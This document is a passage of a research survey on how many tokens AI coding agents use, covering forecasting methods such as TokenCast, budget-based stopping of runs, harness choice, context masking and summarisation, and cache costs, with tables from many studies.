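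AISI found a clearer trend between human time and tokens, but it measured each task by the fewest tokens any agent needed, which removes much of the variation between runs. Its tasks probably also covered a wider range of lengths. Estimates of human time can therefore help distinguish a ten-minute job from a week's work, but they are little help in predicting which of two ordinary repairs will use more tokens.

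### Asking the agent for an estimate

An agent can inspect the code before it starts, so it might estimate its token use better than a person who only reads the problem description. Bai and colleagues tested this with the same eight models and 500 problems. The agent could explore the project and run existing tests, but not repair anything. It then had to estimate its input and output tokens for each phase of the work. The instructions included one worked example, and each model made three estimates per problem.

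The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation. For input tokens, which make up nearly all of the total, the highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi-K2.

All eight models tended to underestimate token use, especially for input. Their input estimates stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions of tokens. One likely reason is that an agent can see how large the files are but not how many times it will have to reread them.

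Without the worked example, most models failed to follow the instructions. The two that followed them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated by even more, so the example did not cause the low estimates. Sonnet's correlations also fell below 0.14.

Producing the estimates also used tokens. GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many tokens on an estimate as on the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 32 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task. Bai and colleagues conclude that such estimates could help flag expensive tasks for approval but are not precise enough for quoting a price.

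### Forecasts that improve during a run

TokenCast, the forecasting method by Ouyang and colleagues, learns from finished runs instead of asking the model for a forecast. It uses decision trees, which combine many simple rules about the data. Before a run, it relies mainly on the task description. During the run, it also uses the current length of the context, whether tests passed, how many items remain on the agent's to-do list and how many calls have brought no progress.

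It uses this information to estimate the remaining tokens in two ways, once directly and once by adding up separate stretches of the run, including the rereading of earlier text. Another model combines the two estimates. Updating the forecast after every call takes about 33 milliseconds in total per run, while the median run takes 129 seconds.

Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested TokenCast on 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models. They never divided one task's runs between training and testing, so TokenCast was tested only on new tasks. The table shows its average error for forecasts made before a GPT-5.4 run starts, as a percentage of mean token use. The simplest alternative always predicts the median of earlier runs.

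| Benchmark | Median of earlier runs | Agent's own estimate | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | 5.7% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Exam questions | 19% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| Software repair | 38% | 32.0% | 30.3% |
| Factual questions with search | 84% | 69.0% | 63.9% |

How well token use can be forecast depends far more on the type of task than on the forecasting method. When an agent answers a question about a long text, the length of the text largely determines how many tokens it uses, but when it has to search, nobody knows in advance how many searches it will need.

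Across all models and benchmarks, TokenCast's forecast error before a run started was on average 2.2 percent higher than the best alternative's. Once the agent had completed at least one call, TokenCast's error was 27.8 percent lower. The comparison is demanding because Ouyang and colleagues picked the best of four alternatives for each model and benchmark after seeing the results, whereas a user would not know beforehand which to choose.

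TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the actual figure 90 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues checked these ranges on tasks that the agents had repeated at least eight times:

| Forecast | Share of outcomes within the range | Average width in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TokenCast, before the start | 82.0% | 752,500 |
| TokenCast, during the run | 91.2% | 379,100 |
| Agent's own estimate, before the start | 52.7% | 354,300 |
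| Agent's own estimate, during the run | 77.0% | 232,000 |

The agents' own ranges were much too narrow. TokenCast's ranges were more reliable, but its starting range was wider than the total token use of most GPT-5.4 repairs, and almost one in five outcomes still fell outside it.

In one example, GPT-5.4 used 243,000 tokens over 21 calls to repair a fault in xarray, a library for working with scientific data. TokenCast first predicted 195,000 tokens, with a range from 105,000 to 334,000. The forecast rose to 282,000 after the 14th call, when an incompatibility with another library prevented the agent from checking its repair. The agent found a way around the problem in the next call, and the forecast fell to 252,000, with a range from 212,000 to 299,000. The repair already worked by then, but the agent used another 92,000 tokens to review and submit it.

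TokenCast needs examples from the setting where it will be used. When Ouyang and colleagues trained it on runs in DeepSeek Harness and tested it in OpenHands, its forecasts before a run had 4 percent more error than always guessing the OpenHands median. With training runs from OpenHands, they had 17 percent less error than guessing the median. On new types of task, its forecasts during a run had 47 percent more error than the agent's own estimates, but 15 percent less once it had learned from 20 tasks of the new type.

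### Stopping runs that will exceed their budget

A forecast can save tokens on runs that would exceed their budget. With only a fixed budget, such a run uses the full amount before it stops. TokenCast can stop it as soon as the tokens used so far plus the predicted remainder exceed the budget.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this by replaying 288 recorded GPT-5.4 repairs with seven different budgets. They set the controller so that as many runs would reach their recorded end as with the fixed budget. These are the tightest, middle and loosest budgets:

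| Budget per run | Runs that finished | Tokens per run, fixed budget | Tokens per run, TokenCast | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 34.6% |
| 277,000 | 59.7% | 210,400 | 165,000 | 21.6% |
| 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 7.8% |

The average saving over the seven budgets was 21.3 percent. This figure compares two ways of enforcing the same limit, so it does not show how much an agent without a limit would save. A run counted as "finished" if it reached its end, whether or not the repair was correct.

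TokenCast with the tightest budget gives the largest percentage saving, but it uses more tokens per finished run than the loosest fixed budget without forecasting. Dividing the tokens by the share of runs that finished gives 335,000 for TokenCast and 312,000 for the fixed budget. With a tight limit, many tokens go to runs that are cut off before they finish.

The agents' own estimates took too many tokens for this purpose. Updating them throughout a run took an average of 166,000 tokens, almost as many as the 173,000 that TokenCast's runs used in total.

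### Planning for one task or a thousand

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes steady resource use in its definition of a reliable agent, because fluctuating costs make budgeting difficult. How difficult depends on the number of tasks. For everyday coding, the TraceLab record suggests a median of about 350,000 tokens per task and a mean of 1.4 million. If the totals follow a log-normal distribution and the tasks are independent, those two figures imply these rough ranges:

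| Number of tasks | Total in nine out of ten cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 to 5 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 to 1.7 billion |

For a single task, a token limit is more useful than a precise forecast. Half of the 288 replayed repairs finished within 234,000 tokens, 80 percent within 440,000 and 90 percent within 604,000. A limit of about 600,000 tokens would therefore give a similar repair a nine-in-ten chance of finishing, and the user can revise the forecast after the first few steps.

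Over a thousand tasks, most of the random variation averages out, but the planner has to start from the mean rather than the median. For GPT-5.4's repairs, the mean implies 476 million tokens per thousand tasks, while the midpoint of the two harnesses' medians implies 280 million, about two fifths less.

Adding up a thousand individual forecasts could produce the same shortfall. The agents' own estimates are too low. TokenCast is trained to minimize absolute error, which favors forecasts near the median of the likely outcomes. When a few runs are enormous, the median is well below the mean.

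A trial run is a better basis for a forecast, but it has to be large. Under the same assumptions, the average from a trial of 100 everyday tasks would have a standard error of about 39 percent. That average would be too low more often than too high, because a small trial can easily miss the rare, very large tasks. Most of the uncertainty in the forecast for a thousand tasks would then come from the trial.

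Errors that affect every task do not average out either. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's median repair took about two and a half times as many tokens in DeepSeek Harness as in OpenHands. If a company ran its trial in one harness and its thousand tasks in the other, its forecast could be wrong by a factor of two or more, however many tasks the trial included.

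## How far can token use be cut without losing results?

Coding agents can often solve about as many problems with 40 to 60 percent fewer input tokens. Their costs usually fall by less, because changing the context disrupts the cache. An agent can save tokens by starting with a smaller context, adding less to it at each step or taking fewer steps. The table applies the earlier formula to the 50-step run that starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,800 per step.

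| Change | Total input | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 million | – |
| Starting context of 5,000 tokens | 2.5 million | 23% |
| Growth of 1,080 tokens per step | 2.3 million | 28% |
| 40 steps | 2.2 million | 31% |
| All three | 1.0 million | 67% |

### A smaller starting context

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured about 16,600 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They measured 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. A model reads this text again at each step, so over 50 steps it would read 830,000 tokens of it in Claude Code and 40,000 in mini-SWE-agent.

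To shorten this text, a developer can inspect the first call, remove the instructions and tools that the work does not need, and check the success rate on test tasks. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that many of the instructions in Claude Code and Codex concern presentation, such as how to refer to users whose pronouns are unknown. On 100 programming tasks, current models with only a command line and no standing instructions solved about as many as they did in Claude Code or Codex, where running them could cost twice as much.

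A shorter start does not guarantee a cheaper run, however. Liu and Han tested three harnesses on the 45 SWE-bench Verified problems that experts expected to take a developer more than an hour:

| Model | Most expensive harness | Solved | Cheapest harness | Solved | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 46% | OpenCode | 40% | 3.2–4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | mini-SWE-agent | 56% | OpenCode | 50% | 1.7–2.0 |
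| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 49% | OpenCode | 42% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode | 60% | Claude Code | 52% | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 81% | OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent | 82–84% | 1.08 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per problem and Claude Code took 104, so the harness with the shortest instructions used the most tokens.

Liu and Han conclude that no harness is consistently better. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13 percent of problems, the same share as rerunning the same harness. But the harness that used more tokens solved slightly more problems with four of the five models. Each of these gaps could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the harness using the fewest tokens may solve slightly fewer problems.

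A general-purpose harness can also cost more than the model maker's own. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the two on 80 tasks. Each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the general-purpose harness with Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Neither harness had a clear advantage in average success.

The harness also affects how many tokens a model writes. Over 64 tasks in imec's *Does your harness*, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 2.1 million tokens in Codex and nearly 4 million in Claude Code, with about the same accuracy.

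*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports the widest gap, with the choice of harness changing tokens per solved task by a factor of 40. Liu and Han's largest cost gap was fourfold, so the 40-fold figure probably shows how badly one combination can perform more than how much an ordinary user could save.

On short tasks, fixed prompt text can make up most of the input. In *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a trimmed harness reduced the tokens used for a small programming exercise from 53,980 to 10,610. The success rate on 257 exercises went from 90.3 to 91.8 percent. Nearly all of the reduction was in input tokens, and output tokens rose slightly.

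*The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional harness with one from the company Writer, using the same models in both. Across 22 tasks and six models, Writer's harness cut average tokens per task by 38 percent, from 14,200 to 8,800, and cost by 41 percent, from $0.21 to $0.12. The quality score rose from 0.78 to 0.81, but that change is too small to establish an improvement with so few tasks. Writer was testing its own product, and the token counts may be incomplete, since $0.21 for 14,200 tokens works out to about $15 per million, the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens alone.

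In everyday work, users can often save more tokens by starting a new session than by changing the harness. In the earlier example of a nine-step task, starting with 20,000 tokens of context instead of 150,000 reduces the input by 83 percent. If the user also carries over 30,000 tokens of background from the old session, the reduction is 64 percent.

### Slower growth

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool results make up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average step of SWE-agent, an open-source harness. The paper compares two ways of shrinking old results.

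The simpler method, masking, keeps all of the agent's reasoning and commands but only the ten latest tool results. When a new result arrives, the harness replaces the oldest of the ten with a short note that it has omitted some lines. The agent can still see that it opened a file, but must reopen it to see the contents.

With the other method, a model writes a summary once 31 steps have built up. The summary replaces the oldest 21 steps, and the latest ten stay as they were. Both methods ran on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified:

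| Model | Solved, full history | Solved, masking | Solved, summaries | Cost, masking | Cost, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | −51% | −55% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | −10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | −53% | −50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | −56% | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | −57% | −55% |

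Masking simply discards the old results, but it did about as well as summarizing. Both methods lowered the share of problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning solved, by four percentage points with masking and nine with summaries.

The number of results to keep also depends on the harness. In OpenHands, success dropped sharply when only ten were kept, and masking matched summaries only after Lindenbauer and colleagues raised the number to 58. In a test on 50 problems, they masked first and summarized only when a run became very long. The combination cost 7 percent less than masking alone and 11 percent less than summaries alone.

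AgentDiet removes text more selectively. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, describe how it works:

1. After each step, the harness looks at the step two places back. If that step has 500 tokens or fewer, the harness leaves it alone.
2. Otherwise, the harness sends it to a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, along with the step before it and the two after it.
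3. The cheaper model replaces irrelevant, repeated or outdated text with short notes.
4. If this saves more than 500 tokens, the harness puts the shorter version into the context.

In one example, a test report shrank from 1,995 tokens to 259. The shorter version omitted the long list of passed tests but kept the one failing test.

| Problems | Model | Input tokens | Total cost | Solved before | Solved after |
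|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | −40% | −21% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| 200 from SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −41% | −26% | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| 300 in seven other languages | Claude Sonnet 4 | −40% | −27% | 40.0% | 39.0% |
| 300 in seven other languages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −60% | −36% | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The input figures cover only the main agent, but the costs include GPT-5 mini.

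Xiao and colleagues first gave the agent a tool for erasing its own old text, but Claude Sonnet 4 often continued with the repair even when told to do nothing but erase. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) avoids this problem and the need for a second model by using the agent model's internal representation of a tool result to decide which lines to keep.

### When removing text costs more than it saves

Removing text breaks the cache from that point on, so fresh tokens rise at first even though the total falls.

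If the harness removes 20,000 tokens from the start of a 100,000-token context, the model has to process the other 80,000 again. Costs in the table are multiples of the price of one ordinary input token, assuming that storing a token in the cache costs 1.25 times that price and re-reading it costs 0.1 times.

| | Next step | Each later step |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the context unchanged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
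| Remove 20,000 tokens | 100,000 | 8,000 |

The removal costs an extra 90,000 units at the next step and saves 2,000 at each later step, so it takes another 45 steps to break even. With Claude Opus 5.5, where re-reading costs 0.05 times the input price, breaking even takes 95 steps. Larger cache discounts therefore make this kind of removal less worthwhile.

The result depends on how much text follows the removed text. If the same 20,000 tokens are near the end, with only 5,000 after them, the removal pays for itself within two more steps at the original prices. This is why AgentDiet edits only recent steps. If the cache has already expired, the removal saves money immediately.

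Masking can be expensive for the same reason. If only the latest ten results stay visible, each step hides one more, and everything after the newly hidden result has to be processed again. If each step adds 1,800 tokens, about 16,000 older tokens are reprocessed per step, which costs as much as re-reading 200,000 from the cache. The halved costs that Lindenbauer and colleagues report may therefore not apply to services with large cache discounts. A harness could avoid most of this reprocessing by hiding old results in batches, perhaps every 30 steps.

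In *ModHarness-RL* (2026), which tests small models, compressing the history lowered the cached share of input from 64–95 percent to 58–72 percent. The number of uncached tokens still fell in three of four tests, by up to 35 percent, because the contexts were much shorter.

Park and colleagues tested three ways of shrinking the context with a current model, GPT-6 Luna, on 100 programming tasks:

| Method | Re-read tokens | Fresh tokens | Cost |
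|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten tool results before they enter the context | −6% | −12% | −5% |
| Remove old lines that the agent is unlikely to need | −22% | 0% | −12% |
| Replace finished stretches of work with short records | −25% | +24% | −6% |

(The costs come from the paper's table; its text gives savings of 3, 12 and 8 percent.) The second method estimates how many steps remain and removes text only when it predicts a net saving, so it usually waits six to eight steps. The third removed the most re-read tokens, but the extra fresh tokens cancelled much of the benefit.

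The gateway between the harness and the model also affects how much input comes from the cache. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a comparison in which Claude Code got almost none of its input from the cache through one gateway, while other harnesses got 56 to 85 percent of theirs. Taking the cache into account reversed several of the cost rankings.

### Lost facts and longer runs

When a summary leaves out something the agent needs later, the agent has to reopen the file or rerun the test. Park and colleagues found that agents later used only 27 percent of the tokens in tool results, but it is hard to predict which ones.

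Xiao and colleagues found that an agent performs worse when its harness deletes too much. On 100 problems, deleting the whole content of every long step after a two-step delay increased the average run from 39.7 to 45.4 steps and reduced the share of problems solved from 65 to 58 percent. Timing also mattered, since runs took 44.9 steps and the agent solved 59 percent when GPT-5 mini shortened each step immediately instead of two steps later.

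Summaries lengthened runs by a similar amount in some of Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15 percent longer with summaries than with the full history. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 steps with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. The researchers suspect that a summary can hide signs of failure and encourage the agent to continue. Masking can lengthen runs too, and did so by 13 percent with Qwen3-32B.

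In Park and colleagues' tests, replacing finished work with short records increased tool calls by 9 percent, partly because the agent had to find dropped information again. The number of steps rose by only 2 percent, since an agent can make several tool calls in one step.

These are averages, so they do not show how many individual runs became longer. When Park and colleagues combined all their methods, 17 to 29 percent of tasks cost more than before, depending on the model. Some of these would have cost more even without the methods, because runs of the same task vary so much. *Context Has a Price* (2026) addresses this problem by separating the direct effect on the cache, with the agent's actions held fixed, from changes in what the agent does in new runs.

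### Fewer steps

An agent that knows its budget can use its steps more carefully. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave search agents a separate limit on searches and page visits. Their Budget Tracker first gives the agent brief advice on how to act when much or little of the budget remains. After each tool result, it adds a note with the number of calls used and remaining. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

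| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Page visits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

With a limit of ten, the agent with the tracker was as accurate as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and cost 31 percent less. But it cost 31 percent more than the ordinary agent with a limit of ten, so the saving came from the low limit, and the tracker prevented the loss of accuracy. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading newer models still struggled to balance tokens, tests and time in a programming contest.

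Asking an agent to make several tool calls in one step can raise its cost. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to do this, it took 19 percent fewer steps but cost 2 percent more, because it made 11 percent more tool calls and added more text to the context. A searchable index of files worked better for questions about a large document collection, cutting steps from 16.7 to 13.5 and cost by 32 percent. The agents rarely used the index for programming.

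A fixed procedure can replace some of the agent's own exploration. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, compared such systems with ordinary agents on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems. AutoCodeRover, for example, looks for suspicious functions, writes several repairs and selects one. The model in each case was Qwen3-32B:

| System | Calls | Input tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover, fixed procedure | 14.7 | 55,500 | 38% |
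| OpenHands, agent | 19.5 | 335,400 | 34% |
| SWE-agent, agent | 35.5 | 440,200 | 28% |

AutoCodeRover, which follows a fixed procedure, used an eighth as many input tokens as SWE-agent and solved more problems. Current models solve far more problems as agents that choose their own steps, so a fixed procedure may no longer have this advantage.

Some combinations of model and harness take too many steps. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the harness Nanobot made 38 requests per task with GPT Sol, while the other harnesses made 9 to 15. Nanobot cost three times as much as the harness OpenClaw but fully completed 24.8 percent of tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 31.0 percent. Stopping runs that are unlikely to succeed, as TokenCast's budget control is meant to do, limits this waste.

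### What a frugal agent could save

Park and colleagues' combined test is the best guide to current models. They ran GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in three harnesses, on 100 programming tasks and 100 document questions. Average cost fell by 23 percent, and the agents solved about 3 percent fewer tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 1 percent fewer, while Luna, which had trouble using the file index, solved 7 percent fewer.

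Savings grew with the length of the original run:

| Tokens in the original run | Cost saving |
|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 7% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 24% |
| Over 1 million | 33% |

Savings on programming tasks averaged only 4 to 20 percent. In one long programming run, input tokens fell by 35 percent, from 4.0 to 2.6 million. Real sessions are two to three times as long as these benchmark runs, so the savings there may be larger.

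A long coding task can realistically use 30 to 60 percent fewer tokens and cost 20 to 35 percent less. A repair that normally takes 1.5 million tokens might take 600,000 to 1 million. The savings from different methods don't simply add up, because two methods may remove the same text. Savings also depend on the harness. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that controlling Claude Sonnet 5's effort cut costs much more in DeepSeek Harness than in Claude Code.

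### Do newer models use fewer tokens?

The best newer models appear to use far fewer tokens than older ones on the same benchmark. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 took about 40 steps and 1.0 million tokens per SWE-bench Verified problem in Xiao and colleagues' harness. The 2026 models that Park and colleagues tested averaged between 8 and 63 steps, and their contexts reached 19,000 to 43,000 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 were generally at the low end. A run of 8 steps that ends with a context of 19,000 tokens uses at most about 150,000 input tokens in total, counting the context again at each step.

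The two studies used different harnesses and problems, so the sixfold difference is only a rough guide. The newer models may also have memorized these projects. Park and colleagues found that the models could recall exact files without searching, an advantage they would not have with a company's private code.

Other evidence shows little saving from upgrading the model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an upgrade changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.3. Changes to the harness can also cancel a model's savings. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which token use nearly doubled with the same model but the score did not improve significantly.

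Spending has grown among Claude Code developers and OpenAI's researchers, so total token use seems to have risen despite any savings per task. People are probably giving agents more and longer work, although no study here follows the same users and tasks from one model to the next.
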